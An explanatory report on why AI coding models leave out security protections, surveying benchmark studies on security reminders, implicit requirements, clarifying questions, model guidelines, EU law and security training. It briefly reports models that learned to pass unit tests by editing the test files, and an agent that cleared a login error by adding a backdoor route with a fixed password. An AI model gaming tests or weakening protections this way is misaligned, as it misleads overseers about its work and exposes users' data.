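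The incentive alone doesn't show that models have picked up the habit, and the measurements here are limited. Højmark and colleagues studied three styles, one of which was error handling. They compared code that catches errors and returns a fallback value, which they call defensive, with code that fails immediately. By that definition, Answer B's refusals are closer to the second kind. They also tested two models that another group had trained to pass unit tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, these models followed the grader's supposed preference about error handling more than the original models did.

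This shows that error handling can respond to what a model believes about its grader. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes fallback code more common, or that the fallbacks hide real errors. Fallbacks also aren't universal, since the open model Kimi K2.5 almost never used them on one set of tasks.

Le and colleagues expected false alarms in the security reward to push the model towards "over-defensive, less functional solutions", so they counted uncertain cases as secure during training. They did not measure how often false alarms had this effect.

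Catching errors can even remove a protection. An endpoint might call a function that raises an error when the invoice belongs to another user. If a handler catches that error and carries on, the endpoint returns the invoice anyway. Measuring defensive coding by counting `try` blocks would rate that endpoint above Answer B.

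## Can models write secure code when they are asked to?

Current models can often write the protections they leave out by default, but how often they do depends on the flaw and the reminder. In tests on web backends, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, wrote code that was both working and secure in 56% of attempts without a security reminder and 66% with a general one. In one experiment, telling a newer model only that its code had to be ready for production more than halved the rate of security flaws. But reminders have done little to reduce flaws in large existing projects or memory errors in C.

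### What a reminder can show

If adding "write secure code" to the invoice request produces the missing ownership check, the model could already write the check but didn't do so by default. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, calls this a specification failure, in which the model does not infer that a security property is required. In a capability failure, the model cannot implement the property.

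A reminder that fails is harder to interpret. The model may be unable to write an ownership check. It may be able to write one but miss that invoices have owners, and so validate only the number. Or it may give little weight to a vague phrase at the end of a long request.

A more specific reminder helps separate these cases. If the model adds the check when told "customers may only see their own invoices" but not when told "write secure code", it could write the check but failed to identify where it belonged. However, a user who can write the specific reminder has already done much of the security work.

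Chance also matters, because a model can write Answer A in one run and Answer B in the next. In *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, a study by the security company IOActive, Flood (2026) had 20 models repeat a set of tasks five times at a setting that makes their output more random. In 13.8% of the tests, a model got full marks in one run and none in another. For such a model, it makes more sense to ask how often it writes the protection than whether it can. A reminder that raises the rate from one time in ten to nine in ten would make the code much safer, even though it teaches the model nothing new.

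Researchers can also use the same app to test whether a model writes secure code when asked and whether it does so unasked. Ong and Vikati (2026) designed 25 tests of stated requirements, such as rejecting an uploaded `.exe` file, and 8 tests of protections the request did not mention, such as slowing down repeated failed logins.

### Three prompts for the same backend

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for separating what models can do from what they do by default. It has 392 tasks, made up of 28 scenarios repeated in 14 programming frameworks. Each task is to write a complete backend, the part of a web app that runs on the server. The model gets a precise description of the endpoints and writes the program in one attempt. The benchmark runs functional tests on the program and then attacks it with working exploits, so a security failure means that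 an attack succeeded, not that a scanner issued a warning.

Vero and colleagues used three versions of each prompt. The first doesn't mention security, the second adds a general security reminder, and the third names the weaknesses that the exploits will test. No ordinary user could write the third version, which the researchers call unrealistic and use to estimate the most that prompting could achieve.

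In the original results, exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs. The general reminder helped models that reason step by step before answering, but not the others. Farinha gives newer figures from the benchmark's leaderboard for Claude Opus 4.5, which reasoned before answering. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the first two.

| Prompt | Working | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Share of working code that is insecure |
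|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 86.2% | 56.1% | 30.1% | 35% |
| General reminder | 84.7% | 66.1% | 18.6% | 22% |
| Reminder naming the weaknesses | 80.9% | 68.6% | 12.3% | 15% |

The general reminder contains no information about the app, so the ten points it added to the secure-and-correct rate reflect protections the model could already write and place. Naming the weaknesses added only 2.5 points more. It also reduced the number of working but insecure programs by another 6.3 per 100 attempts, but most of that drop matches a fall in the number of programs that worked at all.

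When the model was told which weaknesses to avoid, about 12 in 100 programs worked but were still insecure. These programs are the most likely to reflect a lack of ability, although the model may also have failed to follow part of the instruction. The true number is probably higher. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) used language models to write new exploits for the same scenarios, and these marked more than twice as many solutions as insecure. The researchers checked all 71 new security tests by hand and found only one unsound.

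### Why secure code can fail the tests

Opus 4.5 wrote working programs about 5 percentage points less often with the most specific security reminder than with no reminder. Some of this drop may come from how the tests define "working" rather than from a tradeoff between security and functionality.

Farinha ran a related experiment on 28 of the tasks. Software chose relevant requirements from a security manual and added them to the prompt. It saw only the task description, not the exploits. The number of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 17 to 18, while the number that worked fell from 26 to 21. On six tasks, the program worked without the added requirements but failed with them. In four of those, the program was stricter than the test allowed for. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test tried to register with `pass1`. Another would not start because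 the benchmark gave it a secret key of only 11 characters.

Many users would want these protections. A model trained on such tests would lose reward for them, as it did for rejecting invoice −17 in the earlier example. The other two failures were ordinary mistakes. One program rejected every valid input to a calculation, and the other used a library that was not installed.

A second benchmark, of 59 short Python tasks, gave a similar result. The same kind of requirements raised the share of programs that passed every security test from 44% to 78%, but the share that passed every functional test fell from 42% to 34%. The number that passed both rose from 12 to 18, which was not a statistically significant increase. Farinha wrote the manual and ran each task only once per prompt, so other researchers should repeat these experiments.

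The results can also change with the framework. Farinha tested Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent and found that naming the weaknesses raised the number of programs that were both working and secure from 16 to 20 out of 28 in one Python framework, but lowered it from 18 to 15 in another. With so few tasks, both changes could be due to chance.

### One paragraph of requirements and 400 web apps

Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested what happens when a programmer adds the same security paragraph to every request. The study used 100 specifications, from a page that greets visitors by name to platforms with several kinds of user. Two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, each built every app with and without the paragraph, making 400 apps in total.

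The paragraph requires safe database queries, strong password hashing, input validation, secure cookies and several other protections. One sentence covers the flaw in Answer A: "Enforce proper access control so users can act only on their own resources."

Andročec then ran the same scanners on all the apps. Each agent's apps averaged about 20 findings without the paragraph, compared with 13.2 for Claude Code and 13.8 for Codex with it. The paragraph cut the rate of findings by about a third after adjusting for the agent, the programming language and the complexity of the app (rate ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.71).

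The findings are a scanner's reports, and nobody confirmed that any of them could be exploited. Most of the reduction was in reports of missing security headers, weak cookie settings and error messages that reveal too much. These problems are worth fixing, but they mostly involve standard settings. High-severity findings in the apps' own code also fell, from 103 to 54.

The study can't show whether the sentence about access control worked, because scanners rarely detect a missing ownership check. It also can't show whether the apps worked equally well, because Andročec checked only whether they started, which 386 did, and ran no functional tests.

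The paragraph also made the apps bigger, with an average of about six declared dependencies (packages of other people's code) instead of three. High-severity warnings about known flaws in dependencies rose from 198 to 344, so the total number of high-severity findings rose even though the apps' own code had improved. The number of warnings per package did not increase, so the apps had more warnings mainly because they installed more packages.

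All of the new high-severity warnings in the comparable JavaScript apps came through three packages, used for login sessions, password hashing and databases. All 67 apps that used at least one package of this kind had high-severity warnings, while the twelve that used only alternatives had none. Andročec suggests naming suitable packages in the prompt, although this comparison was not planned in advance and only twelve apps used no packages of this kind.

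Agents also added login packages to apps that had no use for them. Andročec compared 38 pairs of JavaScript apps whose specifications mentioned no users or accounts. With the paragraph, 36 of the 38 apps included a package for logins or sessions, compared with 17 without it. The paragraph's requirements were mandatory, so the agents were arguably following instructions, but a programmer who understood the app would have seen that it had no passwords to hash. The agents could write the protections but were poor at judging where they belonged, so the wording of a standing instruction matters.

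The security content may not explain all of the improvement, because the paragraph also made the request longer and led the agents to build more. A paragraph of the same length about something else would have been a useful control.

### "Ready for production"

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, searched 200 publicly accessible web apps for flaws that scanners miss. The coding agents Claude Code and Lovable had written almost all of each app. AI auditors searched the code, an AI agent tested the suspected flaws, and two of the researchers then checked each one. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities across 182 of the apps. Broken access control, which includes the missing ownership check, was the largest category and affected 64% of the apps.

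The researchers also traced how each vulnerability arose. More than half (658) came from what they call hidden security rules, which are protections that an app needs but the request does not state. These are nearly the same as implicit requirements. Another 100 appeared when an agent fixed a visible error by weakening a protection. In one case, an agent got around a login problem by adding a second login route with a fixed password.

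The audit alone can't show whether the agents could have written the protections. Deng and colleagues chose 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and had an agent build the same feature again. They tried eight setups, three times each. The baseline was a short, non-expert request to GPT-5.6-Terra, the middle of three models in its family, and each other setup changed one thing. None of the prompts revealed which flaw the researchers were looking for.

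| Setup | How often the flaw returned | Flaws from hidden security rules only |
|---|---|---|
| Short request | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Plus "write well-structured code" | 22.9% | 24.2% |
| Plus "review your changes" | 23.8% | 24.2% |
| Plus "ready for production" | 11.0% | 6.1% |
| Plus a set of security instructions for the agent | 11.9% | 9.1% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% | 36.4% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 39.5% | 40.9% |
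| Stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 26.2% | 24.2% |

Flaws from hidden rules recurred in 4 of 66 runs when the request included the phrase "ready for production", compared with 16 of 66 without it, even though the phrase includes no instructions for protecting an app. Three quarters of those failures therefore seem to come from the agent's default behavior. The agent may assume that a short request is for a demonstration, and work more carefully when told that real people will use the result. The stronger model did no better than Terra, so greater capability did not improve the default here.

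The most worrying result is that the detailed technical request nearly doubled the rate of flaws, even though it described the same feature as the short one. Based on the agents' records, Deng and colleagues think the agents followed detailed instructions more literally and used less of their own judgement. If so, a model that gets better at following instructions can also become less likely to add a protection they leave out. The experiment doesn't show whether training causes this.

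In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw returned, the agent had explicitly identified the risk. Often it left a warning or a comment instead of fixing the code. Kabanov saw the same behaviour in his July 2026 study.

The sample of only 70 vulnerabilities limits what the results can show. Results differed among the three runs for 22% of the combinations of vulnerability and setup. The researchers also didn't report functional test results, so we don't know whether the safer code worked as well.

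### Where reminders did little

Blain and Noiseux (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Broken by Default*. Across five models and 50 requests, telling the models to follow security best practice lowered the share of flawed programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. But when the same models reviewed 89 flawed programs they had written, they identified 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. Blain and Noiseux infer that models have the knowledge to recognize the flaws but fail to use it when writing code, even when reminded.

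The evidence on reminders is limited. Five models each answered 50 requests, and adding a reminder reduced the number of flawed programs from 162 to 152 out of 250. Mistral Large wrote six fewer flawed programs, and Llama 3.3 wrote one more. The other models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All five date from 2024 or 2025, and Blain and Noiseux left out the most capable models of the time. They did not test a reminder in their larger survey of seven models and 500 requests.

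Their way of finding flaws also needs some explanation. Many of the requests were for programs in C, where the programmer has to reserve memory by hand. This line reserves space for `n` whole numbers of four bytes each:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Suppose the computer stores the product in 32 bits, which can hold values up to 2³² − 1. If `n` is 2³⁰ + 1, the correct product is 2³² + 4, but the stored value wraps around to 4. The program then reserves four bytes and may try to write more than a billion numbers into them. Blain and Noiseux used Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, to find values that cause such errors.

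Blain and Noiseux describe the results as "formally proven" vulnerabilities, which goes too far. The solver proves only that a multiplication can wrap around under the assumptions it is given, not that an attacker can choose `n` or that the program will run on a computer where those assumptions hold. On a typical 64-bit computer, C would do this multiplication in 64 bits, and the value above would not wrap. They did confirm six of seven selected examples by running them, including four memory errors. But the solver supported the findings for only 90 of the 162 flawed programs, and the rest relied on matching patterns in the code. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company that makes the tool.

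The 78.7% is weak evidence that the models understood the flaws, because the tool had marked every program in the review as flawed. A model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%, which is what Mistral Large scored. The review needed to include some safe programs to measure whether models can tell safe code from unsafe code.

The study still shows that vague wording can't explain the failure. The reminder included a specific instruction to guard against integer overflow, the error in the example, yet the rate of memory-allocation flaws barely changed. Either these models could not apply the protection reliably, or the tool did not recognise the protections they added.

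Flood's study for IOActive suggests that a bad security reminder can even make code less secure. Nine models wrote code for 730 requests with six levels of security prompting. Automatic detectors gave each program 0, 1 or 2 points. The table below shows scores as percentages of the maximum and leaves out two intermediate prompting levels.

| Model | No reminder | "Write secure code" | Secure and insecure examples | Review and fix own code |
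|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.9 | 61.7 | 61.8 | 61.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.3 | 59.1 | 59.8 | 61.9 |
| GPT-4 | 56.8 | 55.0 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 54.1 | 51.1 | 59.0 | 54.2 |
| Qwen 3 Coder (30B) | 55.6 | 54.6 | 58.6 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 56.3 | 51.0 | 56.8 | 53.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (7B) | 57.0 | 51.8 | 56.3 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek Coder (33B) | 61.5 | 58.2 | 59.5 | 60.5 |
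| CodeLlama (34B) | 60.3 | 53.9 | 56.0 | 53.6 |

The bare instruction to write secure code raised the scores of both Claude models and lowered those of the other seven. Examples of secure and insecure code raised six of the nine scores. The results did not support Flood's expectation that each level would improve on the one before.

But these scores may not measure security well. With no reminder, CodeLlama, a model from 2023, scored above Claude Opus 4.6, which is far more capable. The study did not test whether the code worked, and there is little for the detectors to find in a simple program. A reminder could therefore lower a model's score by leading it to write more code, as it did in Andročec's experiment. Some of the report's figures are also inconsistent, and another of its tables lists the model in the third row as GPT-4o.

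Small differences could also be due to chance. When Flood ran a smaller test five times, a typical model's best and worst scores were almost 7 points apart. The gains for the two Claude models are more convincing because they appeared at every level of prompting.

### Why the results differ

The age of the model explains part of the disagreement. Newer models and those that reason before answering usually write safer code when given a general reminder about security, while older and smaller ones often don't improve or get worse. Blain and Noiseux's result is therefore a poor guide to models at the end of 2026. But a reminder helped Kabanov's models only a little on real projects, even though they were recent too.

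Andročec suggests that reminders work better for new apps than for existing projects, because in a new app the agent is still choosing the basic settings. The SusVibes results in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fit this explanation, since agents there added features to existing projects and even hints about the vulnerability did not solve the problem. However, Deng and colleagues also had agents add features to existing projects, and the phrase "ready for production" prevented most of the flaws that came from hidden rules.

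The type of flaw is probably more important. Deng and colleagues studied web apps that agents had built from scratch, and many of the flaws came from leaving out standard protections, such as password hashing or permission checks on the server. A model prompted to be careful can add these using what it learned in training. The flaws in SusVibes come from established open-source projects, and avoiding one may require the model to trace an unusual input through code it hasn't read closely, which takes analysis that an instruction to be careful doesn't supply.

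The wording matters because different reminders fix different problems. A general phrase can make the model work more carefully, while a list of requirements also specifies what to protect. Telling the agent to review its changes had almost no effect in Deng and colleagues' experiment, whereas Kabanov's separate security review helped far more. The risk of a list is that the model may build everything on it, including things the app doesn't need.

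The studies also measure different outcomes. Adding a missing header removes one of Andročec's findings but may not stop any of the exploits in BaxBench. Stricter password rules may stop an exploit but make the code fail a functional test, in which case the secure-and-correct rate doesn't improve. A reminder can look better than it is if researchers count only security, or worse if their functional tests contain hidden assumptions.

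For common web protections, a large part of the gap comes from models' default behaviour. On BaxBench, a general security reminder increased the number of secure attempts by about a third of the number that had worked but were insecure without it. A reminder helps little with the harder flaws in established projects, but Kabanov's security review brought out considerably more of the models' ability without further training. Models still failed roughly half of the tasks after the review. Because those failures include code that didn't work as well as code that was insecure, they set only an upper limit on the security skills the models lack.

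## What should a model assume when the user says nothing about security?

If code will handle other people's data or accept requests from strangers, a model should assume that the user wants the protections a careful programmer would add without being asked. For a script that only one person will use or a demo with invented data, the model should build the simple version and mention any missing protection that would matter if other people started using it. It should ask first mainly when a protection would take a lot of work to add and nothing in the project shows whether the user needs it.

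Benchmarks can't settle what a model should assume, because the answer is partly a judgement about what users want and who bears the consequences of mistakes. But experiments show how reliably models meet implicit requirements, and how much it helps to ask about them or write them down.

### Four ways to handle the invoice request

When a programmer asks for "an endpoint that returns an invoice by its number", the model could follow the request literally, add what a competent professional would add, ask a question first, or build the simple version and say what is missing.

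When the model follows the request literally, the programmer gets what they described, has less code to read, and keeps control over decisions about the product. But even Answer A makes visitors log in, which the programmer never mentioned. Every working program contains many choices like this, so a model that reads requests literally still has to guess what the user wants.

A model has good reason to be cautious about adding security the user didn't ask for. Somebody has to read, test and maintain every extra check, and a check can reject something legitimate, as Answer B does with invoice −17. In a script that renames photographs on the programmer's own laptop, an ownership check would protect nobody. A model that always adds more security will sometimes build login systems for apps that have no accounts, as the agents in Andročec's experiment did.

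A competent professional wouldn't put a login page on the photograph script either, so the professional standard already lets a model leave out security that a program doesn't need. What a program needs depends on who will use it, and the model can often work that out from the project. If customers log in to the app and the invoice table has a column called `owner_id`, the model has little reason to doubt that invoices are private.

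Building the simple version and disclosing the gap works well for a demo, but only if somebody reads and understands the disclosure. A beginner would understand "Any customer who logs in can read every other customer's invoices" much more easily than "This endpoint lacks object-level authorisation." Even a clear warning doesn't help if an agent works unattended and the company deploys whatever passes its tests, and the customers whose invoices leak never see the warning. For the invoice endpoint, writing the warning would take about as much effort as writing the authorisation check.

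### When a question is worth the interruption

A small calculation shows when it makes sense to ask. Suppose a program has a probability *p* of needing a certain protection. Adding the protection costs *c*, leaving it out of a program that needs it costs *L*, and asking the user costs *q*. If the user's answer is reliable, the average costs are:

- always add it: *c*
- never add it: *pL*
- ask, and add it only if needed: *q* + *pc*

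Asking takes less time on average than always adding the protection only if *q* < (1 − *p*)*c*, meaning that the question takes less time than the unnecessary work it saves on average. The table uses invented figures in minutes, with *p* = 0.5, *L* = 1,000 and *q* = 5.

| Protection | Always add | Never add | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership check (*c* = 1) | 1 | 500 | 5.5 |
| Complete login system (*c* = 120) | 120 | 500 | 65 |

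With these figures, the model should add the ownership check without asking, because no answer could save enough time to justify the question. It should ask about the login system, however. *L* is the hardest number to estimate. Part of that loss falls on customers who aren't in the conversation, so a user who considers only their own time would set *L* too low.

Most research on clarification measures whether questions help an agent build the right product. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelancing site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. An agent receives an incomplete request, questions a simulated client who knows the full requirements, and then builds the software alone. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking anything, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start.

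The agents had instructions to ask about inputs and outputs, so some of that gain came from learning how the tests would run the software. Because they were told to ask, the study also doesn't show how often agents ask unprompted. But the gap between 49% and 75% suggests that even an agent told to ask will miss or misunderstand some of what the client wants.

Asking more questions doesn't necessarily close that gap. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that as a model asks more questions, its performance on software tasks often levels off or falls, and the burden on the user grows. A model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's performance while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. *CONTRA* (2026) notes that coding agents may ask about things that the user has already explained or that are irrelevant to the task. Its method keeps only questions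 whose answers would change how the program behaves, and it identified the necessary questions better than the coding tools Claude Code and OpenHands did with the same underlying model.

These methods may still miss security questions. *ClarEval* (2026) removes the goal, a constraint or a precise term from short coding problems to test whether agents ask for clarification. Some of these removals are meant to make correct code impossible to write without asking. A missing security requirement doesn't stop an agent from writing code that works. Answer A, for example, runs even though nobody mentioned ownership.

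An older method, ClarifyGPT, has a model write several programs for the same request, then asks the user about differences in their behavior. If every program omits the ownership check, there is no difference to ask about. To find the missing check, a model would have to look for it deliberately, for example by checking who owns each kind of record and who can request it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

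Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document about how their models should behave and use it in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's model Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally" and consider the user's final goals. Claude should also respect "background desiderata", which are implicit standards that an answer should meet even if the user wouldn't think to mention them. For example, a user probably wants Claude to keep using the programming language their project is already in.

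The ownership check fits this description well. A programmer explaining what the endpoint is for might talk about customers finding their invoices and never mention strangers, but would still be upset if strangers could read the invoices. This is an interpretation, because the coding examples in that discussion are about bugs, tests and programming languages rather than security.

One of those examples seems to favour disclosure over protection. If Claude is asked to fix one bug and notices others, it should point them out but need not fix them. However, those bugs are already in the user's code. If Claude writes Answer A, it introduces the flaw itself, and a user who wants working code presumably doesn't want new flaws.

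Askell and colleagues also partly support restraint. They describe excessive caution as a real downside, and they want Claude to respect users' decisions about their own work. If the programmer says that every employee should be able to read every invoice, Claude can voice a concern but should generally build the software that way.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes the default behaviours in the first version, from 2024, which include asking clarifying questions when necessary and being as helpful as possible "without overstepping". Adding an ownership check would be overstepping only if the user didn't want it, so the model still has to guess whether they do. OpenAI's outline of a later version briefly describes a section on basic standards of competence, with factual accuracy, creativity and programmatic use as examples, but the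 description doesn't specify how secure competent code has to be.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes preventing serious harm "to users or others" among its goals, which could cover customers whose private records leak. It handles conflicts between goals through a "chain of command", which ranks the instructions a model receives. But this ranking gives less guidance when no instruction covers the ownership check.

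### Refusing access by default

Security engineers have long had an answer for access to data. In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a program should refuse access unless a rule explicitly grants it. They argued that people are more likely to notice when a program wrongly refuses access than when it wrongly allows it. If a program refuses to show a customer their own invoice, the customer complains and somebody fixes it. If it shows the invoice to a stranger, everything still works for honest customers, and the mistake can go unnoticed for years.

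This principle is a strong reason to include the ownership check when the model is unsure. It is a weaker reason to add every other protection, such as another security package or a limit on repeated requests, because it only concerns who may access something.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires many products to have secure defaults. It covers hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU that people can be expected to connect to a device or network. The manufacturer is responsible for meeting the requirement. The Act defines the manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name, even free of charge. A company that sells an app written by a coding agent would therefore be the manufacturer.

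The Act requires manufacturers, depending on a risk assessment, to supply products with a "secure by default configuration" and protect them from unauthorised access. The missing ownership check concerns access more than configuration. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree to drop the secure configuration for a tailor-made product, but the access requirement has no such exception.

The *Cyber Resilience Act* has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. Its security requirements apply from 11 December 2027, when the Act takes full effect according to the European Commission's timetable.

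The Act treats a private script, a demo and a finished product differently. A script that a programmer keeps private is outside its scope because nobody supplies it to a market. Companies may show non-compliant prototypes at demonstrations and release unfinished software for a limited testing period, as long as a visible sign states that the product doesn't comply. The law therefore allows companies to do with unfinished software roughly what a model does when it builds the simple version and tells the user what security is missing.

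Whether the Act covers the invoice endpoint depends on what the business sells. If it sells a phone app that can't show invoices without the endpoint, the endpoint counts as part of the product. A website without such a product may fall outside the Act, although its customers need the same protection.

### How reliably models fill the gaps

A user who relies on secure defaults needs the model to supply them consistently. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models meet unstated requirements in general. They collected 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated half of the requirements for its task, and the researchers checked whether the answers also met the other half.

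A model counted as having guessed an unstated requirement if at least 98% of its answers met it. Three models from 2024 and early 2025 guessed 41.1% of these requirements overall. They guessed 70.7% of those about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% of conditional requirements, such as warning about the weather when it might disrupt a trip.

None of the 60 requirements concerned secure code, and newer models may do better. Still, the weakness with conditional requirements is relevant because the ownership check matters only if the records belong to particular people.

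For security, even 98% may be too low. Suppose a model includes the ownership check 98% of the time and writes 100 endpoints that need it. If omissions are independent, the chance that all 100 have the check is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

The defaults also changed when companies updated their models. Across versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, compliance with 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20% after an update, almost twice the rate for stated ones. After one GPT-4o update, the model was 48% less likely to write product descriptions that were easy to skim. A secure default could weaken in the same way even if the programmer's requests stayed the same, and the change would be harder to notice than a change in format.

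The models met a smaller share of requirements when prompts listed many of them, which limits how much users can gain by stating every requirement. When a prompt stated one requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but the models also missed many that had no obvious conflict with the rest.

Developers also tended to write down requirements that models would have followed anyway. Without being told, models followed 65.2% of the requirements that Yang and colleagues had taken from existing prompts. Only 14.3% of the requirements from those prompts were conditional, meaning that they applied only in some situations. A programmer with limited space should write down conditional requirements, like the ownership check, before the ones that models already follow.

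### Four ways to write the ownership rule

How well a written rule works depends on where the code will run. The invoice program could be a local script that reads an invoice from a file on the programmer's laptop, a private demo that runs as a small web app with invented customers and invoices and that only the team can reach, or a public endpoint that serves real customers.

The table compares what four possible instructions require of a model that tries to follow them. It does not measure how often real models succeed.

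| Instruction | Local script | Private demo | Public endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write secure code" | Needs little, but may prompt pointless checks | Leaves the model to guess how much a demo needs | May lead to a safe database query without an ownership check |
| "Use safe database queries, validate input and require login" | Asks for a login that nobody needs | Asks for a login system for invented customers | Allows code that does all three and still leaks invoices |
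| "A user can read only their own invoices" | Changes nothing, since there is one user | Asks for a check that protects only invented data | Requires the ownership check |
| A default with exceptions and a duty to disclose | Allows the model to skip the check | Allows the model to skip the check if it says so | Requires the ownership check |

The instruction "Write secure code" is the shortest and works in any project, but it relies on the model to identify what needs protecting. A list of security mechanisms is easier to follow and check. But the list would prevent the invoice leak only if it included the ownership check, and whoever wrote the list would then have already found the problem.

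Stating the outcome gives the model a goal and lets it choose the method. The outcome can also be tested directly by logging in as a second customer.

The sentence covers more than that one test. If the model adds `AND owner_id = {current_user.id}` to the end of Answer A's query but still pastes the invoice number into the command, a visitor can request `1043 --`. In SQL, `--` begins a comment, so the database ignores the ownership condition and returns a stranger's invoice. The code passes a test that requests plain `1043` but violates the rule, so a good set of tests also needs hostile input.

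A list of outcomes can miss some, because somebody has to think of each one. For example, a rule about reading invoices doesn't stop a customer from deleting someone else's. The model might also treat the list as complete, since the agents in Deng and colleagues' experiment produced more flaws after detailed requests than after short ones. Adding that the list is only a minimum would help.

The last kind of instruction states an outcome, when it doesn't apply, and what to do then. For example:

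> A signed-in user can read only their own records. You may leave out this protection if the program has a single user, or if all its data is invented and nobody outside the team can reach it. If you leave it out of a program that other people might later use, explain in one plain sentence what they could do and what must change before they use it. If you can't tell which case applies, keep the protection.

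This is the best of the four options for a rule that has to work across different projects. It leaves the check out of the script and the demo but still requires it for real customers. But it is the longest option, and it relies on the model to judge the situation correctly. The exceptions should depend on facts about the program, such as who can reach it, because an agent trying to make a test pass could use a vague phrase like "where appropriate" to skip the check.

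Demos also often become products. If the only warning was in a chat three months earlier, the programmer who connects the demo to real invoices may never see it. A note in the project's documentation, or a setting that stops the program from starting with real data, would be more useful.

The user can remove much of the uncertainty by saying where the code will run, as Deng and colleagues did in their experiment with the phrase "ready for production."

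### Putting the rule in a project's instructions

Programmers don't have to repeat security rules in every request, because many coding tools read standing instructions from a file in the project, such as Copilot's instructions file or Cursor's rules. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) publishes a guide to writing these files, with sample text to adapt. In the announcement, *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions*, Balter and Wheeler (2025) argue that code assistants need explicit security instructions because they learn from a lot of insecure code and don't truly understand context.

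The sample text is mostly a long list of mechanisms, covering safe database queries, secure password handling, error messages, containers, and particular functions to avoid in C. OpenSSF doesn't recommend using all of it. It advises keeping instructions concise and specific, and warns that irrelevant ones make a model more likely to write unnecessary or even incorrect code against attacks that can't happen. It also advises against telling the model to act as a security expert, because some experiments found that this didn't help or made the results worse.

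A general list isn't enough. For example, the sample includes an instruction for "role-based access checks where appropriate", which depend on what kind of user is making the request, such as a customer or an administrator. The invoice's owner and the stranger are both customers, so a role-based check would let both in. The file also needs to include the project-specific fact that each invoice belongs to one customer.

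OpenSSF bases its recommendations on expert opinion and published advice, and it invites people to experiment. Other standing security instructions helped in experiments by Andročec and by Deng and colleagues, but neither result shows how well OpenSSF's sample instructions work.

Yang and colleagues tested a website-building prompt that Cursor users had shared. The model met 44% of the requirements with the original 431-token prompt and 47% with a 121-token prompt, which came from a search for the most useful subset of instructions. It did best, at 54%, with a 654-token prompt that the researchers had rewritten using feedback on each requirement. These averages don't show how security changed, but they suggest that a team should test its instruction file and remove lines that make no difference.

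For the invoice app, a few sentences could cover most of what the model can't infer from one function: real customers use the app, each invoice belongs to one customer, and the ownership rule applies to every endpoint that returns, changes or deletes an invoice. The project should also include the test with a second customer, run after every change. That test will catch a missing check in any endpoint it covers, even if the model doesn't follow the file or a new version has different defaults.

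## Can training supply secure defaults without breaking the code?

Training can make small models write safer code without making them worse at programming, but the gain shrinks when researchers also check that the code works. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* compares three training methods using a combined score for safety and function. The newest, SecCoderX, raised the score by 2 to 3.5 points out of 100, while the two older methods lowered it. These methods mostly teach models to avoid flaws visible in a short piece of code, so we can learn little from their results about the missing ownership check.

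### Teaching a model to prefer its own fixes

SafeCoder learns from security fixes in public projects, which are scarce. Xu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PROSEC*, had language models create the examples instead. Their method, ProSec, starts with a model that has finished its other training:

1. Claude 3.5 Haiku takes an ordinary coding request and a type of flaw, and rewrites the request so that the flaw is easy to make. For cross-site scripting, the new request might involve a web page that displays visitors' text.
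2. The model in training answers the new request several times, and a static analyser picks out the flawed answers.
3. The same model gets each flawed answer back with a description of the flaw and tries to fix it. The analyser checks the result.
4. Preference training teaches the model to prefer the fixed answer to the flawed one.

The third step works because a model can often fix a flaw when somebody points it out, even if it makes the same mistake by default. ProSec tries to train the model to avoid such flaws without being prompted.

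The model can learn to apply a security fix where it isn't needed. If a function that cleans up text appears only in the fixed answers, the model may start using it everywhere, even in programs that just print a message on the programmer's own screen. Xu and colleagues therefore added pairs that teach the model to prefer its ordinary code to the code with the security fix when it gets the original, ordinary request.

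ProSec cut the share of flawed programs from 52% to 26% for CodeLlama-7B and from 51% to 33% for Phi-3-mini. Both models also did slightly better on general coding tests. CodeLlama, for example, went from 25% to 29% on one and from 35% to 40% on another.

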